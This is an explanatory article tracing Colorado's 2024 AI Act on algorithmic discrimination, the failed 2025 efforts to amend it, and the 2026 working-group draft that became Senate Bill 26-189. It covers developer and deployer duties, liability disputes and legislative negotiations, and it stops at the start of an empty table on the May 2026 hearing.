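# Colorado's March 2026 proposal to replace its AI Act

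## What Colorado's 2024 AI Act required

On March 17, 2026, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, convened by Governor Jared Polis, proposed a bill to replace the state's 2024 law on artificial intelligence with a narrower one. The Colorado General Assembly based *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) (the 2026 Act) on the group's text, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) (the March draft). Polis signed the 2026 Act on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

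The group wanted to replace the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) (the 2024 Act), which Polis had signed on May 17, 2024. It dealt with discrimination by software in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, medical care and similar matters. It was the most sweeping American law on AI bias when Colorado enacted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026), compared it to the European Union's AI Act because both attach duties to "high-risk" systems.

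A scoring system can put a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it and the software never receives data on who belongs to the group. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented a case in *Science* in 2019. A large academic hospital used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for a program of extra care. The algorithm scored each patient's risk by predicting the cost of their care, and race was not among its inputs. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the scores understated how sick the Black patients were. At the score where the hospital automatically flagged patients for the program, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of flagged patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

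No single patient could have noticed this bias. Researchers needed the records of almost 50,000 people to find it. That difficulty is the main argument for requiring companies to look for bias before anyone complains, and most of the 2024 Act consisted of such requirements.

### Which businesses, systems and decisions it covered

The act placed duties on developers and deployers. A developer was anyone doing business in Colorado who developed an AI system, or who deliberately changed one in a way that created a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. A deployer was anyone doing business in the state who used a high-risk AI system. In a case like the hospital's, the company selling the score would be the developer and the hospital would be the deployer. A hospital that changed the score and so created a new risk of discrimination could be both.

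Whether a system was high-risk depended on its use. Any AI system counted if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident got something, or on its cost or terms, in any of eight areas:

- education
- employment
- financial and lending services
- essential government services
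- health care
- housing
- insurance
- legal services

The phrase "substantial factor" decided how far the law reached into decisions that people make with software at their elbow. An output was a substantial factor if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it was capable of altering the outcome. The legislature added that the term included any prediction, recommendation or other content about a person that served as a basis for the decision. A human could therefore have the last word and the system would still be high-risk. At Obermeyer's hospital, doctors decided whether to enroll patients with middling scores, with the algorithm's assessment in front of them. Under the Colorado definition it would not have mattered whether the score changed a doctor's mind in a given case, because it was enough that it could. (The 2026 Act asks instead whether an output did "materially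 influence" the decision.)

The Act did not treat a system as high-risk if it was intended only for a narrow procedural task, or if it looked for patterns in past decisions and was not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment. It also excluded 18 kinds of ordinary technology, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, spam filters and chatbots with a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Because a tool that did neither was not high-risk to begin with, it is hard to see what this list excluded.

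The Act targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included age, race, color, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, disability, genetic information, reproductive health, veteran status and limited proficiency in English, along with any other class protected by state or federal law. The word "impact" extended the definition to cases like the hospital's, where a neutral-looking rule has lopsided results. Because the treatment or impact had to be "unlawful", a difference in results between groups counted only if some other law already forbade it. The definition also excluded a business's use of a high-risk system solely to test for bias, or to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity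 or redress past discrimination.

### What developers owed

A developer's basic duty was to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act did not define reasonable care, which is the standard in ordinary negligence law and means roughly the care a sensible business would take in the circumstances. The duty covered only risks from uses that the developer intended and had contracted for.

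The rest of the developer's duties concerned information, most of it for the deployer. A business that buys a hiring tool usually cannot see how the vendor trained it, so the developer had to supply:

- a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate ones
- summaries of the kinds of training data, and an account of how the developer had checked the data's sources for bias
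- the system's purpose, intended benefits, outputs and known limitations, including the risk of discrimination
- how the developer had evaluated the system before sale, and what it had done to reduce that risk
- how people should use and monitor the system, and how they should not use it

The developer also had to give the deployer, as far as feasible, the information it needed to assess the system's effects, for instance in model cards (short standard descriptions of a model and its test results). A developer that used a system only in its own business did not have to produce this paperwork.

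The developer had to post a public statement of the types of high-risk system it offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination, and to update the statement within 90 days of any substantial modification. If a developer's own testing showed that a system in use had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or if a deployer credibly reported that it had, the developer had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer about the risks. The attorney general could demand the documentation at any time, though developers did not have to disclose trade secrets to deployers or the public.

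### What deployers owed

Deployers also owed reasonable care, and their duty was wider than developers' because it was not limited to the uses the developer intended. They had other duties at each stage of using a system.

A deployer had to set up a risk-management program before using a system, and keep running and reviewing it for as long as it used the system. The program needed a written policy that named the processes and staff for identifying and reducing the risk of discrimination. Whether a program was reasonable depended partly on the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data, and partly on how the program compared with outside standards. The Act named the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it also accepted equivalents.

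The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system at least once a year and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. This written review covered the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, performance measures, and safeguards, as well as any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and an assessment done for another law counted if it was similar enough. Deployers had to keep the records for three years after they stopped using the system. They also had to check separately every year that each system was not causing discrimination. Such a review might have caught the hospital's problem if someone had compared the scores with how ill the patients were, rather than checking only whether the scores predicted cost, which they did well.

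Before using a high-risk system in a decision about someone, a deployer had to tell the person it was doing so, describe the system and its purpose in plain language, and give contact details. It also had to explain any right the person had under Colorado's privacy law to opt out of automated profiling.

If the decision went against the person, the deployer also had to explain the principal reasons, including how and how much the system had contributed, what type of data it had processed, and where the data came from. The deployer had to give the person a chance to correct errors in their personal data and to appeal the decision. The appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal was not in the person's interest, such as when delay might endanger life.

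Deployers had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems on their websites, much as developers did, and also describe in detail the information they collected and used. If a deployer discovered that a system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

The act also required any business offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers, whether or not the system was high-risk, to make sure consumers knew they were dealing with AI. The only exception was when this would be obvious to a reasonable person.

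### The presumption, the defense and the exemptions

The phrase "reasonable care" gives a business little practical guidance, so the Act tied it to specific duties through a rebuttable presumption, which is a conclusion that a court must draw from certain facts unless the other side brings evidence against it. If the attorney general sued a developer or deployer that had carried out the duties in its section of the Act, along with any the attorney general had added by rule, the court would presume that the business had used reasonable care. The attorney general could still try to prove otherwise, for example by showing that a company had completed its impact assessment but ignored the findings. The documentation and assessments were mandatory, so a business that skipped them broke the law as well as losing the presumption.

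The Act also offered an affirmative defense, meaning one that the business itself has to prove. The business had to show both that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, an internal review, or adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), and that it was otherwise following a recognized risk framework. This framework requirement was stricter than the one for the risk-management program, where the NIST framework and the ISO standard were alternatives. For the defense, the Act joined them with "and", so a business relying on those two had to comply with both. Otherwise, it had to follow an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general had designated.

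Both protections applied only in cases brought by the attorney general. If a rejected job applicant had sued under ordinary anti-discrimination law, the employer could not have relied on the presumption.

The act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from running a risk-management program, completing impact assessments and publishing the website summary. To qualify, a deployer could not train the system on its own data, and any continued learning had to use data from other sources. It also had to keep to the uses that the developer had disclosed and give consumers any adequate impact assessment that the developer had provided. These conditions applied for as long as the system was in use. A 30-person staffing agency that bought a résumé screener and used it as sold would have qualified, but would have lost the exemption once it tuned the screener on its own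 past hires. Exempt deployers still had to use reasonable care, give consumers notices and explanations, allow corrections and appeals, and report to the attorney general. Small developers had no exemption, so a three-person start-up selling a hiring tool had to provide the same documents as a large software company.

Some regulated businesses fell partly or wholly outside the Act. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurance algorithms counted as compliant. So did banks and credit unions if their regulators already examined them under AI rules that were at least as strict and required regular audits for discrimination. The Act exempted systems that a federal agency had approved. It also exempted health providers and insurers covered by the federal medical privacy law for AI recommendations that a clinician had to act on and that were "not considered to be high risk", but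 it did not specify who would make that judgment. It is unclear whether this exemption would have covered the hospital's risk score. A business claiming an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

### Enforcement that never began

Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 Act, which treated violations as unfair trade practices under the state's consumer protection law. The Act gave individuals no right to sue over violations, but it did not affect their rights under other laws.

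Nobody ever had to comply with the 2024 Act. Its duties were to start on February 1, 2026, until the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved the date to June 30, 2026. The 2026 Act was signed about six weeks before that date. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote the day after the signing that the old law "will not take effect". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, calls it "never implemented".

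The 2026 Act's repeal of the old law, like most of its other provisions, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the 2024 duties were still in the statute book on June 30, 2026. But they went unenforced because of a lawsuit that the AI company xAI had filed against the attorney general, Phil Weiser, in April 2026 to overturn the law. Weiser then told the court that he did not intend to enforce it, or any replacement, until he had finished making rules, according to Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) of April 27 made that commitment binding. It bars Weiser from even opening an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and xAI need not file that request until 28 days after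 the final rules. Because only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 Act, a business that ignored it in the second half of 2026 ran no risk under it. The rules that Weiser's office proposed on August 11, 2026 implement the 2026 Act, as set out on the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

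## Failed attempts to amend the 2024 Act

Less than a month after the 2024 Act became law, Colorado's leaders promised to rewrite it. Over the next 15 months, a task force, a bill and a special session of the legislature failed to produce a new text. The only change legislators passed was a five-month delay to the Act.

### Second thoughts at the signing

Polis told lawmakers on May 17, 2024 that he was signing the Act "with reservations". According to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), he asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune" the Act before it took effect, so that it would not hold back new technology in the state. Some technology companies and trade groups had wanted him to reject the bill. A week later, business groups told him in a joint letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), that the overwhelming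 majority of their concerns "remain unaddressed".

On June 13, Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser published an open letter together with Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader and the Act's main sponsor. They promised to revise the law before it took effect, and to focus on:

- narrowing the definition of AI to the most high-risk systems
- regulating the developers of those systems rather than smaller companies that use AI inside software they buy
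- replacing proactive disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact
- making clear that a consumer's right of appeal meant an appeal to the attorney general
- other measures to attract technology companies, especially young ones

They also said they were open to delaying the law so that it could match rules in other states.

Some of the letter's proposed changes went well beyond fine-tuning. Investigations after the fact depend on someone noticing a problem, and the patients scored by the hospital algorithm in Obermeyer's study could not have noticed theirs. Appeals would also have gone to the attorney general instead of the deployer, which makes the hiring or lending decision and would have heard appeals under the 2024 Act. Rodriguez signed the letter, but neither of the bills he wrote in 2025 made these two changes.

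### The task force

The legislature had also set up a task force to recommend changes. Its 26 members were two Democratic and two Republican legislators and 22 people from business, labor, universities, government and advocacy groups. Rodriguez chaired it, and Representative Brianna Titone, a Democrat who had sponsored the Act in the House, was vice chair. The task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025.

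The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), published in February, proposed no legal text. The members sorted the issues by how likely they were to agree on them. They found apparent consensus only on "a handful of relatively minor" changes, which they did not list. They thought that with more time they could agree on a more precise definition of consequential decisions, the lists of exemptions, the documents that developers give deployers, and the timing of impact assessments.

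They expected other issues to need a package deal. Industry wanted a different definition of algorithmic discrimination, for example, but whether consumer groups could accept one depended on what businesses would have to do about discrimination, and on who would enforce it. The members reported firm disagreement on:

- the meaning of "substantial factor"
- the duty of reasonable care, including whether to have one at all
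- the exemption for small deployers
- whether businesses should get a right to cure, meaning a chance to fix a violation before the attorney general acts
- protection for trade secrets
- the consumer's right to appeal
- the attorney general's rulemaking powers, and possibly the law's start date

The Colorado AI Impact Task Force's *Final Recommendations* (2025) added trade secrets, rulemaking and timing to the list of firm disagreements. A draft dated January 30, the day before the final meeting, had put all three among the issues that more time could settle. The members recommended further talks, which left Rodriguez to write a bill without agreement on its central terms.

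### Senate Bill 25-318

Rodriguez and Titone introduced the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) on April 28, nine days before the session ended. The bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers, along with the duty to report risks of discrimination to the attorney general. It would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of AI in a way that violates an existing anti-discrimination law. Zweifel-Keegan described this as abandoning the 2024 Act's own legal test, although the old definition already covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact.

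The bill would have exempted most developers that publish their model weights (the numbers that determine what a model does) for anyone to use. It would also have exempted start-ups from the disclosure duties if they had raised less than $10 million, earned less than $5 million a year and generated revenue for less than five years. Most duties would have started in January 2027.

The proposed changes were more mixed for deployers. Some of their duties would have applied only if an AI system made a decision or was its "principal basis", a narrower test than "substantial factor". Rejected applicants would have lost the right to appeal if someone else had already filled the job. But deployers would still have had to complete impact assessments, expanded to cover accessibility, labor law, privacy and unfair trade practices. They would also have had to tell consumers more about decisions involving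 AI.

Nobody testified for the bill at its only hearing, on May 5, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025). The Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The trade group TechNet and the Colorado Bankers Association wanted amendments, and the AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, was neutral.

TechNet's Ruthie Barko said that "substantial factor" was still too vague and that the seven days the bill allowed for curing a violation were too few, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. Her members wanted the law to cover only decisions made without human review. The bankers worried about software that blocks suspicious card payments. The bill exempted anti-fraud tools unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one, but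 it counted banking transactions among consequential decisions, so the exemption seemed not to cover the software the banks wanted it for.

Labor and consumer advocates thought they had already conceded a lot. According to The Colorado Sun (2025), Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO told the committee that industry had received 90% of what it wanted. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had served on the task force, also thought industry had won nearly all the changes it sought. But he considered the remaining law strong, and possibly the best advocates could get at the time.

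Rodriguez had realized a couple of weeks earlier that the bill was not reaching consensus, but he introduced it hoping for a late breakthrough. By the hearing he was ready to drop everything in it except a short delay of the law, from February 1 to April 14, 2026. The technology association wanted a delay until the end of 2026. He asked its president, Brittany Morris Saunders, whether his bill was an improvement. She answered that if her board had thought so, it would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill. Rodriguez then asked the committee to kill his bill, and it did, 5 to 2. Just before that, the committee's Democrats had voted down a Republican amendment to delay the law until January 2027.

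The bill was introduced too late for anyone to fix its drafting, and the people it was meant to satisfy still opposed it. When it failed, the 2024 Act remained unchanged and was due to take effect 18 days into the next session.

### The push for a delay

Polis seemed surprised. Later that day he sent legislators a letter asking them to delay the Act until January 2027. Weiser, Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, U.S. Senator Michael Bennet and U.S. Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed it. All the signers were Democrats, as were the sponsors who had just let the bill die. They argued that a pause would let consumer advocates, businesses and other states work out a balanced framework. But the session had only two days left, and the Senate would have had to vote twice that same Monday to revive the bill in time.

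At about 10:30 the next night, Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, moved to add the delay to an unrelated bill on the attorney general's duties, which needed preliminary approval by midnight. Titone talked for most of an hour and kept offering amendments until the deadline passed, as The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025) recounts. Both the delay and the bill died. Titone argued that companies had already had plenty of time to prepare and would use any more to seek repeal.

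### The special session

Polis called legislators back on August 21, 2025, mainly to close a $783 million budget gap. In his proclamation, printed in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025), he estimated that the 2024 Act would cost state agencies nearly $5 million a year. He asked for a simpler and cheaper law, and suggested that legislators also consider delaying the Act. Rodriguez had wanted to leave the matter until January.

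Legislators brought four competing bills, most of which Wilson, in *At least 4 bills to reform sweeping AI law expected*, described before the session:

- Rodriguez, Titone and Representative Jennifer Bacon proposed Senate Bill 25B-004, the "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act", to replace the 2024 Act with disclosures, a right to correct data, and liability for developers.
- Lindstedt and a bipartisan group proposed House Bill 25B-1008, which had industry backing. It would have stated that existing civil rights and consumer protection laws apply to AI, and required businesses to tell people when they were dealing with AI.
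- Representative Ron Weinberg, a Republican, wanted to limit consequential decisions to employment and public safety.
- Senator Mark Baisley, also a Republican, wanted to repeal the 2024 Act and state that existing discrimination law applies whatever technology a business uses.

A Senate committee rejected Baisley's bill on the first day. He then offered a similar text as an amendment to Rodriguez's bill, but the amendment failed 22 to 13. Lindstedt's group soon reduced its bill to a delay until October 2026. That left the Sunshine Act as the only serious attempt at a new law.

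As first drafted, the Colorado General Assembly's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) was much shorter than the 2024 Act. It did not impose a duty of reasonable care or require a risk-management program or impact assessment. Developers would have had to analyze the risk that their systems would break discrimination or consumer law, and give deployers the results. Deployers would have had to identify the system to people before using it, and afterwards tell them the 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced its output. People could then have corrected any inaccurate data.

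EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, wrote that the bill came out of talks that public interest and labor groups held with schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses. Most of these institutions and businesses buy AI systems rather than build them, so they stood to gain from a law that put more of the responsibility on the seller. Titone made the same argument for the bill, and the June 2024 letter had also included a promise to shift the burden toward developers.

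The bill would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable if a deployer's use of a system facilitated a violation of any law, so an injured person could collect all the damages from either one. This rule would not have applied if the developer could prove that the deployer had misused the system and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse.

Developers objected that they neither make hiring decisions nor control how customers adapt their software. At the first hearing, Rodriguez asked Adams Price, chair of the technology association's board, about a system that causes harm even though the customer used it as intended and did not modify it. Price replied that someone should be liable, but that the developer should not be jointly liable, because it has no relationship with the consumer. The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest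 obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*, which reported the exchange, also quoted the state's chief data officer warning of "substantial legal liability" for the state.

Late on Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez offered a new version. It made the developer jointly liable only if the deployer had used the system for its intended or advertised purpose and in a way the developer intended or could reasonably anticipate, and if the deployer's own data and judgment had not materially altered the output. The Sum & Substance listed these conditions with an "or" between them, which would have made the rule far broader, but the text in the journal uses "and". Industry leaders attacked the amendment for removing the original defenses. Its wording, though, looks narrower than the clause it replaced, because a developer would no longer have been jointly liable if the deployer had materially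 altered the output. It still covered the unmodified system in Rodriguez's question to Price, the case on which the two sides disagreed in principle.

The Senate adopted the amendment but removed it the same night at Rodriguez's request so that he could keep negotiating. Leading Democrats told colleagues they had the outline of a deal. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the deal was collapsing by Monday morning, mainly over liability. Rodriguez blamed "big tech" and said that business, consumer advocates, labor and educators had all come together. But business was not united, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce said the proposed liability would have raised legal risks for all businesses. Groups representing school boards and school executives welcomed the delay that followed.

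The bill had passed each of its two Senate committees by a single vote, and Senator Judy Amabile, a Democrat sponsoring the rival bill, had voted no in the second. Facing likely defeat, Rodriguez replaced the whole text with a delay of the Act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The Senate passed the new version 32 to 2, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, and Titone took her name off the bill in protest. The House first voted for October 1, then accepted June 30 and passed the bill 48 to 14 on August 26, The National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025) reported. Polis signed it two days later.

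### The disagreements that kept coming back

Dropping the duty of reasonable care from proposed amendments did not end the dispute over responsibility for discrimination. The task force could not agree on whether to keep the duty, and Rodriguez left it out of both of his 2025 bills, but neither concession won industry over. In August he also offered to drop the impact assessments if developers shared liability for harm. Technology companies preferred to keep the 2024 Act, whose duties they had called unworkable, and try again in 2026. This suggests that they objected to being held responsible for what happened when customers used their products, as well as to the paperwork.

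The two sides also failed to settle how much a system must contribute to a decision before the law applies. Industry wanted to exempt decisions that a human reviews. Rodriguez partly met this demand in SB 25-318 with the "principal basis" test for deployers, but the version of the Sunshine Act that left its first committee covered any system whose output was a "contributing factor" in a decision. That version expressly included scores that a human reviewer considers. The same committee did resolve the bankers' narrower complaint by exempting banks' anti-fraud tools and ordinary account transactions.

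Another recurring dispute concerned what businesses owed a person after a decision. The task force split over the right to appeal. SB 25-318 narrowed that right, and the Sunshine Act replaced it with a right to see and correct data. Critics then called the Sunshine Act's list of 20 characteristics unworkable, and Rodriguez reduced it to a general description that people would have to request.

The start date was contentious because it affected everyone's bargaining power. Industry had a reason to compromise as long as the 2024 Act was about to take effect, and each postponement weakened that reason. In August, Titone proposed May 2026, which she said would keep the parties negotiating in good faith, according to the Kiowa County Press. The June 30 date gave legislators the whole 2026 session to replace the Act before it took effect.

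In January 2026, on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast episode *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), Rodriguez acknowledged that he had consulted large technology companies closely on the original law but had probably worked too little with small businesses and start-ups. Venture capitalists had since also joined the dispute. He said that before the special session, he and Polis had discussed bringing in an outside facilitator, and that civil society groups and some technology groups agreed to the idea. Polis then hired one for the working group that began in October 2025.

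## The working group, its vote and the bill that followed

In a letter dated October 13, 2025, less than seven weeks after signing the delay, Polis asked a new working group for evidence-based policies that would reduce bias, avoid ambiguity, help innovation and economic growth, and fit national standards. He told the members to study other states' laws, including California's, and to consider enforcement together with developers' and deployers' duties. He wrote that "Colorado should not go it alone," according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025). Polis wanted Congress to take up the issue, but it had not.

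### Who sat on the group

Polis drew the members from three blocs: AI developers, companies and public agencies that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups that had mostly pushed for tighter rules. The Denver Post reported 18 members, according to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *In the News*, while The Gazette reported 19, plus two who could not vote. The difference does not affect the result, because nobody reported a vote against the draft.

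The governor's office said the members represented consumers, hospitals, school districts and other users of technology, along with large and small technology companies, according to MeriTalk's *Revised Colorado AI Framework Wins Governor’s Support*. Those who spoke to reporters about the group's work included:

- Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce
- Adam Burrows, co-founder of Range Ventures, a Denver venture capital firm that works with dozens of companies
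- Anaya Robinson of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado
- Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project, an advocacy group
- Roger Gose, technology director of the Garfield County school district, who represented the Colorado Association of School Executives

The Colorado Technology Association, which had opposed Rodriguez's bill in the spring of 2025, also had a seat on the working group. Large technology companies and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition took part.

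Polis left out lawmakers and lobbyists, though both had served on the first task force, the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. Only five of its members joined the new group, among them Furman and Robinson. Polis said that with no elected officials involved, he was asking the people who knew the issue best to develop a framework. Organized interests were still represented, since the Chamber and the technology association both took part and both lobby on AI bills.

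A professional facilitator, Berrick Abramson of Confluence Strategies, ran the talks. Furman said she had suggested using a facilitator a year earlier, and in August the Chamber had proposed a new working group under a mediator. Route Fifty's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026) credits the Chamber with recommending the working group.

Furman, a leading business member of the group, was optimistic about the new format but called the schedule "aggressive". She also said that if the group failed, she would support delaying the 2024 Act again, beyond June 30.

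### Five months of closed meetings

The group met in private. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that business and technology groups were often on one side of the discussions, with civil rights and labor groups on the other. Members met more often once the 2026 legislative session began in January, and focused on liability, appeals and several key definitions.

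Privacy may have made compromise easier, but it also means that outsiders know about the bargaining mostly from members who supported the result. Burrows gave one of the fuller accounts in The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026). He and Sam Gilman, who like Molina worked for the Community Economic Defense Project, acted as go-betweens for the business and consumer groups. Burrows said they were "pretty skeptical at the beginning because people were so divided". He said the sides disagreed most about liability and enforcement, which took hundreds of hours of discussion.

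The group compromised on several points that had defeated earlier bills. Its draft divided liability between developers and deployers according to fault, instead of making them jointly liable as Rodriguez's August bill would have. It let people request human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Companies and schools had warned that unlimited appeals under the 2024 Act would tie up their staff. The draft also removed the reporting requirements that Burrows's side disliked most.

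Schools won a more specific concession. Gose said small and medium-sized districts lacked the money and staff to comply with the 2024 Act. The draft let them handle notices, corrections and requests for reconsideration through their existing procedures under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the federal law on student records.

Unlike the first task force, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group wrote its recommendations as a bill. It labeled this version "KILO", the radio alphabet's word for K, which would make it the eleventh draft if the group lettered its drafts in order.

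The working group repeatedly postponed its final vote while it worked on late disputes, Coltrain and Klamann (2026) reported in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* for The Denver Post. One dispute was over whether to exempt hospitals and the insurance industry completely. The draft's list of consequential decisions includes both health care services and insurance. Discussions of other parts of the text ran so late on the night of Monday, March 16, that Furman suggested another delay. Polis announced the agreement the next day.

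### What "unanimous" meant

Polis thanked the members for reaching "a unanimous agreement on AI policy". All the voting members had said yes, but Coltrain and Klamann found that nearly every participant voted for the draft with "targeted revisions", meaning that they wanted amendments. Burrows said he was one of the few who voted for it as it stood.

The members did not all want the same amendments, and a change that satisfied one could upset another. They had no agreed way to settle such conflicts after the vote. They had agreed to send this draft to the legislature without agreeing on what the final law should say. The governor's office acknowledged this, saying that the legislative process would deal with "refinements".

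The technology association said its yes vote depended on revisions. Its president, Brittany Morris Saunders, said she looked forward to "seeing this progress reflected in the forthcoming legislation". Furman said the draft "isn't a completely finished product" and that revisions were still coming in, but she hoped it would stay as intact as possible. She especially liked how it handled liability and that it created no new private right of action. Molina called the draft "real progress toward fairer technology accountability" and said the members would try to keep it centered on consumers.

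The working group had not worked out how to get its proposal through the legislature, and Robinson said the process from there was "clear as mud". Furman and others wanted the group to stay united while legislators and outside interests proposed amendments. Robinson thought it would be interesting to see whether the members could do so.

The legislators left out of the working group now had to pass its text. Rodriguez mattered most, because he had kept tight control of the earlier bills. He had arranged committees to get the votes he wanted, according to Coltrain and Klamann, and had killed his own bill when he expected others to change it in ways he disliked.

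His first response was cautious. The Colorado Sun (2026) quoted him as saying, "The devil's in the details." Although he was not in the group, he had already told the governor's office that people should have access to the decision about them and a chance to correct it. He also wanted the law to have effective enforcement.

He was more supportive the next day. He told Axios, in *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* (2026), that he was willing to sponsor the bill, though parts of the draft needed tweaks and he still had to vet it. He was reassured that the group had kept important provisions on transparency and discrimination, and said its members were not "throwing the baby out with the bath water". This was a generous reading from the main sponsor of the 2024 Act, since the draft dropped that law's duty of reasonable care and its impact assessments.

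Titone was less sure. She considered the recommendations a good starting point but doubted that legislators would pass such a bill without substantial changes. She said the members had voted yes, but with "many caveats", and called the draft a meaningful step only if the bill could "stay on this trajectory".

### How much of the draft survived in the bill

Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, more than six weeks after the group's vote. The session had 12 days left, only three more than when he introduced his failed 2025 bill. But this time the main interest groups had already negotiated the text, and the bill had a wider set of sponsors.

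Senate President James Coleman joined him as a prime sponsor, and Representatives Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon, both members of the Democratic leadership, sponsored the bill in the House. The cover of the introduced bill also lists Baisley, the Republican who had tried to repeal the 2024 Act in August, and Titone, who had taken her name off the bill that delayed the Act. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists Lindstedt and Amabile, two sponsors of the August bill that competed with Rodriguez's, among the eventual cosponsors. The Republican leaders of both chambers, Cleave Simpson in the Senate and Jarvis Caldwell in the House, were also cosponsors.

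Rodriguez said that "98%" of the bill came from the group's proposal and that he had revised the wording to make it easier to understand. According to The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026), he said the only change he had asked for was an end date for the right to cure. Route Fifty wrote that the bill "closely resembles" the draft, and Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) said it reflected "many" of the recommendations.

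The two texts largely support Rodriguez. The bill applies to the same seven kinds of decision as the draft, and its test for whether a system materially influences one is almost word for word the same. Deployers still have 30 days to explain an adverse outcome, and both they and developers must keep records for three years. But the version that the Colorado General Assembly published on introduction differs from the draft in more than style. The changes affect:

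- the right to cure, which fell from 90 days to 60 and applied only if a cure was possible
- the first notice to consumers, which deployers had to give before using a system rather than when using it
- the notice after an adverse outcome, where the draft had promised information about human review only "if available"
- the definition of a developer, which gained an exclusion for systems used only in research
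- notices of updates, which developers could now give through public release notes if they alerted each deployer
- the conditions that trigger developers' record-keeping, which no longer included a "reasonable expectation" that a system might be used in consequential decisions
- the rule on when a lender's federal notice also satisfies Colorado's requirements
- facial recognition, because a limit that the draft had placed on the exception for fraud prevention now appeared only in the exception for sanctions compliance
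- the attorney general's rulemaking, where the bill's clause on disclosures omitted the draft's requirement for written comments and a public meeting

Rodriguez's figure is therefore a reasonable rough description of how much text the bill borrowed, but it is less useful for measuring what changed for the parties, because a small edit can matter a great deal to one of them. Burrows, for example, said he was comfortable with everything in the bill except its language on the right to cure. He said a start-up founded two years later might not know which disclosures applied to it, and should have the same chance to fix a violation as any other business.

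The group's draft included a right to cure that gave businesses 90 days, and The Sum & Substance described the provision on the day of the announcement. The Gazette incorrectly reported that the group had left the right out because its members disagreed about it. Rodriguez limited the right in the bill, which shortened the cure period and gave the right an end date.

### The hearing on May 5

The Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee heard the bill four days after its introduction. At the only hearing on Rodriguez's bill a year earlier, nobody had testified in favor. This time 12 witnesses supported the bill, ten asked for amendments and none opposed it. Abramson, the facilitator, testified as neutral. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records these positions:

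| Witnesses | Supported the bill | Asked for amendments |
| --- | --- | --- |
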